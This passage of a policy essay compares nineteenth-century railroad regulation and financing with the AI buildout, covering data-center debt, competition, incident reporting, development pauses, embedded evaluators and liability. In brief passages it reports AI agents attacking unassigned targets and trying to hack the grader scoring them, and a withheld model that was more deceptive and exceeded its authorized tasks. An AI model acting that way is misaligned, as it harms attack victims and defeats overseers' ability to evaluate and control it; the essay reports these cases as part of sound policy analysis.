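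By the 1970s, the industry's average return on equity was below 2 percent. Track-defect accidents per ton-mile of freight doubled between 1966 and 1974, though Savage notes that heavier freight cars were also breaking more rails.

Regulation could also cause accidents more directly. Under a rule called open routing, a shipper could make one railroad transfer its cars to another, even if the first could carry them the whole way. Each transfer meant more switching in yards. In *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties*, McLaughlin (2022) objects to a proposal to let more shippers demand such transfers as protection against local monopolies. McLaughlin calculates that in 2019 an hour of switching was 2.7 times as dangerous for train crews as an hour of ordinary running. On these figures, a 1 percent increase in switching would injure or kill about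 four more people a year.

### The Staggers Act and the 89 percent estimate

The Staggers Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates, sign private contracts with shippers and close unprofitable lines more easily. The industry's average return on equity rose to 6 percent by the mid-1980s and 12 percent by the mid-1990s. Accidents also fell steeply, and Ellig and McLaughlin estimate that the Act accounts for about 89 percent of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013.

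It measured regulation by counting words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules, with more weight for passages likely to concern railroads. One index covered safety rules and another covered economic rules. A statistical model then related the accident rates of eight large railroads to these indexes, the Staggers Act, the state of the economy and a general time trend.

The accident rate fell from 2,292 per hundred million train-miles in 1978 to 358 in 2013. Before the Act, more safety rules were associated with fewer accidents, and more economic rules with more accidents. Afterwards, adding safety rules made no clear difference. Ellig and McLaughlin conclude that safety rules had made up for the weak incentives of badly regulated companies, and mattered less once the companies could earn enough to maintain their track.

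There are several reasons to doubt the 89 percent figure:

- The model has accident rates for only three years before the Act, which supply 24 of its 274 observations. These were also unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway.
- When the model used changes from one year to the next, the main Staggers effect was no longer statistically significant, although there was still evidence of an early improvement that faded.
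- Counting words does not measure enforcement. Savage reports that the government wrote its track standards in the early 1970s but did not greatly increase inspections until 1978, just before accidents began to fall. Inspections and spending on track then rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The figure also uses only the model's terms for the Act itself, although the model lets the effects of safety and economic rules change after 1980. With both indexes at roughly their levels around 1980, one version of the model implies that the Act eventually lowered the accident rate by about 2,000, more than the entire decline. With the indexes at their averages for the whole period, the same version implies that the Act raised the rate by about 1,000. Neither result is believable, because three years are too few to show how accident rates would have changed under the old system.

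The general claim that deregulation improved safety is much better supported than the estimate. Railroads spent far more on track from 1982, when they could afford it, and they did less switching. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that companies finally "had the money" to do what its inspectors had been asking for. Deregulation and federal inspection could both have helped. According to Hagley's *Back on Track American Railroad Accidents and Safety 1965-2015*, which introduces an interview with Aldrich about a later book, Aldrich credits federal safety regulation with drawing attention to bad track and tired crews, and deregulation with giving railroads the money and incentive to deal with them.

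The Mercatus Center suggests that later safety rules achieved little because many of them specified equipment instead of results. Savage cites a rule that made railroads replace wheels that had certain heat marks, at a cost of about $100 million a year. In 1982 the railroads produced evidence that the marks did not indicate damage, but they got no waiver until 1995. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 avoided this problem with couplers by not specifying a design.

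The same argument resumed after an overheated wheel bearing derailed a freight train carrying dangerous chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. *The Wrong Track* (Stout 2026) opposes a bill that would require two-person crews and set federal standards for the trackside detectors that find hot bearings. Stout works for a research group partly funded by companies. Stout points out that accidents per million train-miles fell by 38 percent between 2005 and 2025, and that the large railroads promised about 1,000 more detectors soon after the derailment, without waiting for a law. But they made that promise in March 2023, the month senators introduced the first version of the bill, so the threat of regulation may have encouraged them.

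## How AI financing and market power compare with the railroads'

Like railroads, AI companies must spend heavily before they earn anything from what they build. But some of the world's most profitable companies pay for much of the AI buildout themselves, and most of the money goes to chips that may be out of date within a few years.

### How large the buildout is

Investment in AI data centers and their equipment was about 0.8 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Claims that AI has outgrown the railroads rely on projections instead. The best known are in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Columbia Business School study released as a draft in March and revised for the Brookings Institution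 in September.

| Investment in the United States | Period | Average share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, March draft | 1865–90 | 2.4% |
| Railroads, September version | 1870–90 | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1905–25 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–73 | 1.6% |
| AI, measured by Juniewicz | first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| AI, projected in March | 2025–32 | 2.8% |
| AI, projected in September | 2025–32 | 3.63% |

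Measured AI spending in early 2026 was therefore about a third of the railroads' average share. This figure excludes power infrastructure, which the projections include, but power infrastructure is a small part of the cost.

The projection rose by 30 percent in six months, so it is sensitive to assumptions about which announced data centers companies will build. The September version projects $10.3 trillion of investment by 2032. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), it also assumes companies will never complete 226.9 gigawatts, or 43 percent, of planned capacity. British companies similarly built only about half of the railway mileage Parliament authorized during the mania of the 1840s.

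According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh warned in an interview that the historical figures come from different kinds of data and that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and cars. The AI figure includes chips and other computing equipment, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of a new data center. Without this equipment, the September projection would fall to roughly 1.2 percent of GDP, about half the railroad share. Chips aren't the same as locomotives, but the claim that AI will be the bigger boom depends heavily on counting the chips.

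The 2.4 percent figure for railroads is an average over 25 years, including years when building almost stopped. It doesn't support Columbia Business School's description of the March projection as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak". Peaks were much higher. Odlyzko's figures imply that British railway construction took up around 7 percent of the economy in 1847.

A large buildout may also do less for the economy than its size suggests. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that AI investment accounted for essentially all American growth in the last quarter of 2025. But much of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to account for imports and estimates that the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices doubles the estimate to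 0.6 percent.

### Profits, loans and shares

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made over $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, about four times their 2020 total. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that these investments will pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time in a full year, exceed the cash the companies earn from operations. The New York Fed's *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) notes that the largest technology companies had already spent more than they earned in the third quarter of 2025.

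Until then, the hyperscalers could pay for most of their building without outside funding. The Northern Pacific had to stop building at the Missouri River in 1873 because it had no lenders and hardly any traffic. If every lender lost confidence in Microsoft, it could still build data centers with its software profits, though fewer of them.

Outside money is becoming more important. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers will need $2.9 trillion for computing between 2025 and 2028, and that outside investors will supply more than half. About 40 percent of the total would be debt, including some $800 billion in private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

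Independent AI laboratories are in a weaker position. As of March 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh thinks they could not have financed large data centers alone. The laboratories rented computing from the hyperscalers, and lenders financed the buildings because the hyperscalers had good credit. A laboratory that spends more than it earns has to keep finding new investors, as American railroads did.

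Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The buyers paid in full at once, so the company cannot demand more money from them later, and it owes them no interest. The offering made the company more secure, but it also gave ordinary investors a larger share of any losses.

Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* tries to infer the big companies' expectations from their investment. It argues that companies spending this much risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. In its model, the planned investment makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. This estimate reflects what companies believe, and British railway investors in 1845 also spent as if they expected an enormous increase in revenue.

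### Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta originally owned all of Hyperion, a planned data center campus that will cost around $30 billion. It then sold 80 percent to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. The venture therefore owes about 90 percent of what the campus is worth, while Meta's own debt was 25 percent of its book value.

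The lenders wanted two decades of steady payments, but Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. They agreed on five four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. If Meta doesn't renew, the venture will put the campus, or the part Meta no longer wants, up for sale. If it sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. For example, if the guarantee were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

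Meta will have to pay either the rent or the guarantee, but American accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now. The venture, however, pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. The difference will cost Meta more than $5 billion over the life of the loan, through higher rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the extra cost is worthwhile for Meta because investors value it as a fast-growing software company and might pay less for its shares if it looked like an owner of heavy infrastructure.

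These arrangements are common. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had promised about $970 billion in lease payments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets.

British railways used Lloyd's bonds for a similar purpose in the 1860s. Nobody knew how many of these bonds existed, whereas outsiders have been able to add up the hyperscalers' leases. It is harder to find out who would lose money if the tenants stopped paying, because investment funds can pass their loans on to others. *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes 2026) makes this complaint. In November 2026, the Bank of England also warned about the risks of AI borrowing.

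If Hyperion falls in value, its owners, Blue Owl and Meta, will lose money first. After that, Meta's guarantee protects the lenders as long as Meta can pay. But Meta would be most likely to leave after demand for AI computing had collapsed, when the campus would sell for little and other hyperscalers might be in the same trouble.

Chip designers, cloud companies and AI laboratories also depend on one another through investments and supply contracts, so a problem at one can quickly spread. Crédit Mobilier's owners took money out of the railroad they controlled. The main worry about these circular AI deals is instead that some sales may depend on money from the seller, which would make demand look stronger than it is.

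### How long the equipment lasts

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts thirty, the equipment loses an average of $1.12 billion in value a year and the rest loses about $87 million.

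AI investors therefore can't wait long for customers. People who bought shares in the London and South Western Railway in 1835 had done well by 1844, after years of bad news, because the line was still there when the passengers came. By contrast, most of the chips a company buys in 2026 will be worth very little by 2035. A five-year useful life is only an assumption, and owners can keep using old chips for longer if computing is scarce. But newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so replacing old chips eventually becomes cheaper, even if they still run.

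The argument that railway bubbles left something useful behind applies to only about a third of the spending on AI data centers. Power connections may be the most valuable part, because getting one can take years. The buildings are less certain to keep their value, because new generations of chips use more power and need different cooling.

A bankrupt railroad usually kept running because its track had no other use and the towns along it still needed trains. A bankrupt data center could more easily lose its only tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that many hyperscalers that lease data centers also own some, so if demand fell they might move their work to their own and leave the leased ones empty. Unlike a railroad, a bankrupt laboratory would leave behind a trained model, which the buyer could copy at almost no cost.

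### Revenue so far

William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and identified about 200 booms that required a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) finds that AI shares two features with the booms that ended in busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the building.

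They think AI differs from the railroads because it already has customers. By their estimates, AI infrastructure revenue is 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service, so it could fall by 30 percent and still cover that cost. This is good evidence that people want the data centers companies have already built, but it is less reassuring if much of the revenue comes from AI laboratories spending their investors' money.

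British railways were also earning good money in 1845, but investors wrongly assumed that thousands of miles of new line would do as well. For AI too, the greater risk is in what companies have ordered but not yet finished. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64 percent a year, or about 2.7-fold in total, to cover the data centers companies have committed to for the next two years.

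The railways needed slower growth than AI companies do, but for much longer. Their revenue would have had to rise by about 39 percent a year from 1845 to reach £60 million in 1852, but it grew by about 14 percent. AI companies may reach their target more easily, because their sales have been growing extremely fast and need to keep doing so for only two years to cover current commitments. They can also cancel undelivered chip orders. However, each new round of orders raises the revenue they need.

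Share prices will not settle the question soon, because construction can continue after they fall. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks the stock market looks "bubbly", and AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. British railway shares peaked in 1845, two years before construction spending did, because shareholders had already promised the money. Long leases commit AI companies in a similar way, although the hyperscalers can cut other plans much faster than a railway could abandon a half-built line.

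### Competition between AI companies

Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, like building a railroad between two cities. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that training can take tens of thousands of chips in a single data center. Answering one more customer's question then costs very little by comparison. Laboratories therefore have the same reason to start price wars that railroads had, since any price above the cost of answering helps pay for training.

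AI laboratories have much less local power than the railroads had, though. Shippers in Gilman could use only one railroad, while a business anywhere can buy from several laboratories over the internet. Carollo and colleagues name five that dominate in the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI. Switching is harder for customers who have built their software around one model, but it is still much easier than moving a farm.

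An AI company's lead also wears off quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a competitor who waits two years can match today's model with a ninth of the computing. No one could have built a second line from Chicago to New York for a ninth of the price of the first. To stay ahead, an AI company has to pay the fixed cost again and again, which limits how many companies can compete at the frontier but keeps pressure on those that do.

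Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also hold prices down. They still have few users in the United States. In a March 2026 poll, fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used these models, and business data showed a similar figure. But they have recently gained a large share on services that send each request to the cheapest suitable model. An open model can restrain prices even with few users if customers can switch to it.

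The closest parallel to railroad power may be cloud computing. Laboratories rent much of their computing from a few companies, some of which compete with them. Google, for example, develops leading models and rents computing to other laboratories. It could favour its own models when chips are scarce, much as a railroad that owned coal mines could favour its own coal. Congress dealt with that conflict in 1906, when the Hepburn Act barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced.

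### Treating AI as a common carrier

Some legal scholars want to apply common-carrier or public-utility law to AI. A company would then have to serve all customers on reasonable terms, without secret discounts for the largest, and a regulator might also limit its prices. Another version would separate cloud computing from model development, so that no developer rented essential equipment from a competitor.

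The case for price control is strongest for cloud computing, because laboratories have few other places to go and moving a large training run is difficult. It is weaker for the models while several companies compete to sell them. Price control also requires a regulator to decide how much a company may earn on its equipment, which depends on how long the equipment will last. The Interstate Commerce Commission took four years to settle one dispute over the Southern Railway's grain rates, and many AI chips could become obsolete in that time.

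A duty to serve everyone could also make AI more dangerous. Railroads rarely protected anybody by refusing to carry a farmer's wheat, but an AI company may have good reason to refuse a customer who wants help with a cyberattack, or to keep a new model from the public until it has better safeguards. Common carriers can refuse dangerous goods, and lawmakers could write a similar exception for AI. But a company could misuse it to shut out a competitor, and a regulator would need considerable expertise to tell whether a refusal was justified.

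Regulation might even protect the largest companies from competition. The 1887 Act's short-haul rule may have discouraged railroads from cutting their long-distance rates. A rule against charging customers different prices for AI could have the same effect, because a laboratory that cut its price to win one big customer would have to cut it for everyone.

### What a crash might do

No frontier AI company has yet been through a crash, so we can only infer how one would affect dangerous development. Furman's model implies that a crash would do only modest damage to the economy as a whole. If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, GDP would lose roughly the 0.6 percent it had gained, and would lose it faster than it gained it. The loss would be larger if large lenders also failed, as they did in 1866 and 1873.

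A crash would probably delay the largest training runs, which need new data centers. It would slow research less, because existing chips would still work and bankrupt owners could rent them out cheaply. If algorithms kept improving at the rate that Carollo and colleagues cite, a laboratory that bought no chips for a year could end the year doing work that would have required three times as many chips at the start. That improvement might slow, since researchers need computing for their experiments, but laboratories would have less reason to reserve computing for customers if demand had fallen.

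The crash would probably also leave fewer companies in control, as the railroad failures of 1893 did. Hyperscalers with profits from other businesses would be the obvious buyers of failed AI laboratories. With fewer competitors, each survivor might more easily delay a risky model, and governments would have fewer companies to inspect. But the survivors would have more power over customers and more influence over regulation.

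Safety could suffer before any company failed. Savage argues that when a railroad is close to bankruptcy, its shareholders have little left to lose and so gain less from paying to prevent a disaster. The same argument applies to AI laboratories. A laboratory running out of money would have a strong reason to release a model early and shorten its safety tests.

American trainmen died at a lower rate during the depression of the 1890s than in the years of heavy traffic before and after it. If customers used AI less after a crash, some everyday harms might also decline. The risks of developing a more capable model would not fall with them, because a laboratory takes many of those risks before it sells the model.

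## How AI hazards and oversight compare with the railroads'

When Congress passed the coupler law in 1893, it knew roughly how many railroad workers were hurt coupling cars each year, and it could require a device that already worked. Lawmakers who want to prevent harm from AI usually have neither advantage. But the US government has already made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, while Britain's early railway inspectors never had the power to take a working line out of service.

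### Harms that are hard to count

A brakeman's crushed hand had an obvious cause, and the injury happened in one yard on one day. The harms people blame on AI are more varied, and their causes are often disputed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, following Florida in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. A court deciding such a case may have to consider what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

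AI can also do damage that no user asked for. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their work (Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the incident as one of two reasons for deciding that the industry should slow down. The other was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors.

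The harm that worries Amodei and many researchers most is loss of control, in which a capable AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. It differs from coupling accidents in almost every way that mattered to the railroad reformers:

| Hazard | Has it happened? | Can officials count it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling accidents in 1893 | Thousands of times a year | Yes | Automatic couplers |
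| Injury to a chatbot user | Alleged in lawsuits | Partly, because the cause is often unclear | Safeguards that sometimes fail |
| Cyberattack by AI agents | Yes | Partly, because some victims never find out | Better computer security and monitoring |
| Lasting loss of control | No | No | None that anyone has shown to work |

A worn coupler on one train did not make couplers fail on others, but every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. If many infrastructure operators relied on the same model, one flaw could affect all of them on the same day. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out that people can copy software without limit, so harmful activity can grow fast enough to overwhelm a society's defences. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also argues that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work and will probably never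 be able to control them perfectly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

Shared flaws also make it harder to learn from statistics. Coupling killed 310 trainmen in 1893. A hazard with a 1 percent chance each year of killing 31,000 people at once would kill as many per year on average, but there is a 90 percent chance that it would kill nobody in ten years. If a safety rule halved the risk, the chance of a decade without deaths would rise to 95 percent. Officials would probably see no deaths in that decade with or without the rule, so they could not tell whether it had worked. By contrast, the coupler law's effect was visible in the injury figures within a year of the final deadline.

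### What incident records exist

No government publishes a count of AI injuries comparable to the railroad figures the ICC began publishing in 1889–90. The best-known public record, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports, so it has the same weakness as the *Railroad Gazette*, which listed wrecks but missed most of the men who died in the yards. Journalists report an unusual chatbot conversation or a large cyberattack, but they may never hear about thousands of people who follow bad medical advice from AI.

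Official reporting of AI incidents has begun with the most serious events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, but the definition excludes most harm to individual users. The state must publish anonymous summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report.

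Amodei wants a federal law requiring companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also welcomes White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China. Railroad history suggests that the first figures on AI incidents will be hard to interpret. Deaths among railroad workers fell after 1907 but reported injuries rose, probably because reporting improved. A rise in reported AI incidents after 2026 could come from new reporting duties, wider use or more dangerous models.

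### How much delay companies will accept

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Amodei agrees that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he thinks companies can partly counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

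Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 show that a company will sometimes hold back. OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

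OpenAI's decision to hold this model back is good evidence against the claim that AI companies will release anything they can sell. But the company released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it did not have to wait long for something to sell. Customers would also have disliked a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. OpenAI therefore had a business reason to hold the model back, just as railroads bought air brakes partly because the brakes made freight trains more productive. A harder test would be whether a company would hold back a model that its customers liked but that endangered other people.

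Anthropic's decision looks more costly. The company was due in November to begin its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed this until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

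Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, however, and investors did not seem worried. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, to $98.85. This is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because the share is volatile, the rise covers only one morning, and Amodei announced other measures at the same time. Investors may have approved of the caution or thought the delay was too short to matter.

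Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, came close to that second view. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is still doing research during the six weeks and can use any improved methods when training starts.

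Amodei also announced a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for two weeks in research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

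| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. Research can continue during the wait because the company still has its previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from one forecasting model and are very uncertain. They also assume that the rule stays in force throughout a period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

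Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He measures the delay against Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland measures it against the time needed to make very capable AI safe, which he puts at many years. Both can be right, in which case a company could give up much of its lead and still add very little to the time the world has to prepare.

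That would be a good reason for a law that binds every company. Railroads that had already bought automatic couplers wanted the others to do the same, and Anthropic has a similar interest in making its rivals accept its own restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* acknowledges that critics have accused the company of seeking regulation that would favour it (Amodei, 2026). A waiting period might well protect whichever company was ahead when it began, but that does not make it a bad safety rule, just as the railroads' interest in requiring automatic couplers did not make the couplers dangerous.

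### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies much as railway inspectors did on the lines, though at the companies' invitation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

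Outside evaluators matter because AI companies otherwise write their own safety reports. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei, quoted by Brittney Ball, concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". British railway companies could also choose what to report until Parliament provided for inspectors in 1840.

| | British railway inspectors in the 1840s | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 |
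|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Act of Parliament | Agreement with the company |
| Power before opening or release | Board of Trade could postpone an opening from 1842 | None |
| Power afterwards | Advice and publicity | Advice and publicity |
| Control over reports | Board of Trade | Evaluator, subject to the company's redactions |

AI evaluators can examine a system before anyone is hurt, a great advantage over railway inspectors, who learned much of what they knew from wrecks. However, the evaluators depend on an agreement that the company can decline to renew if it dislikes their report. The Great Northern Railway of Ireland could not turn inspectors away, though it could ignore their advice on brakes.

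Amodei's proposed law would make every frontier company accept embedded evaluators and would require testing by government agencies or government-licensed organizations. Lifland supports both measures. AI models are technically harder to test than railroad brakes. An inspector could judge an automatic brake by disconnecting the pipe and seeing whether the train stopped, but no comparably simple test can show that an AI model will behave well in every situation its users put it in.

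President Trump's administration has so far preferred promises to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. That possibility gave the companies a reason to keep their promises, as British railways had whenever Parliament threatened to legislate on brakes. But many British trains still lacked proper brakes when Parliament acted.

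### Federal power with few published rules

Federal officials can do more to an AI company than an 1840s inspector could do to a railway, but the public learns less about how they decide. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the legal publication Lawfare argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

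The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Britain's Board of Trade, by contrast, had little power over working lines but published reports on what had gone wrong. If officials withdraw an AI model without publishing their reasons, other developers cannot learn what to fix, and outsiders cannot tell whether the officials found a real danger or wanted to punish the company.

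Amodei's outline would let the government block the training, internal use, or commercial release of dangerous models. It would also require a clear administrative process to prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. Officials could still publish the evidence behind a disputed judgement.

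The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has used more familiar powers. CBS News confirmed in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change its models' design. The ICC did not get comparable power to summon witnesses about accidents until 1910. But consumer law deals mainly with what companies tell and sell to customers, so it is much less suited to a model that endangers people who have never used it.

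A new federal AI agency would also be less independent than the ICC, which Congress meant to insulate from short-term politics. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the leaders of such agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo explains. A president could now remove officials who blocked a favoured company's model, though voters would at least know that the president was responsible.

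### The dispute over state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, but California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither state requires a particular technical safeguard, so their laws are more like the early accident-reporting acts than the coupler law.

Members of Congress have proposed replacing state rules with a national standard, which is called pre-emption. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*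 (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

A stronger Senate draft in September would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It too would override state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) expects different state laws to continue for now but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely.

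Railroads had a strong practical case for national safety rules because freight cars crossed state lines and could not change couplers at each one. State AI reporting laws differ in their definitions and deadlines, but companies can usually satisfy several of them by following the strictest. The case for a single AI standard would be stronger if states began to require incompatible changes to the models themselves.

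When the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating interstate railroad rates in 1886, no government controlled those rates until Congress acted the next year. A pre-emption law with weak federal duties could leave a similar gap in AI safety oversight, and a three-year gap would be long in an industry where companies release new models every few months. The Senate draft would reduce this danger by creating federal powers in the same law that removes the states' powers.

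### Liability, insurance and private regulators

Lawmakers could also make AI developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. Railroads became more careful after Congress raised the cost of a worker's death. People harmed by AI may face some of the same obstacles to compensation that injured brakemen did. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer can blame the criminal, much as a railroad blamed a fellow servant. If a user follows dangerous advice from a model, the developer may argue that the user should have known better.

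A duty of care like the one in the Senate draft would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The victim would still have to show what a reasonable developer would have done, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. The coupler law avoided this problem by holding railroads liable if they broke its standard, however careful they had been. Lawmakers cannot easily copy that rule for AI until they can write an equally clear standard.

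Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would be well worth the money for society but not for the developer. In Savage's theory, failing railroads had this problem because they were poor, but an AI company could have it even while making record profits.

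Compulsory insurance could help with smaller harms, because insurers would charge careless developers more and might refuse to cover some uses. It would work less well for catastrophes. Insurers base premiums on past losses, and there are none for these risks. They also rely on most customers not making claims in the same year, but a flaw shared by millions of copies of an AI model could lead many customers to claim at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance but capped their liability for a major accident, so victims or taxpayers might have to bear losses above the cap.

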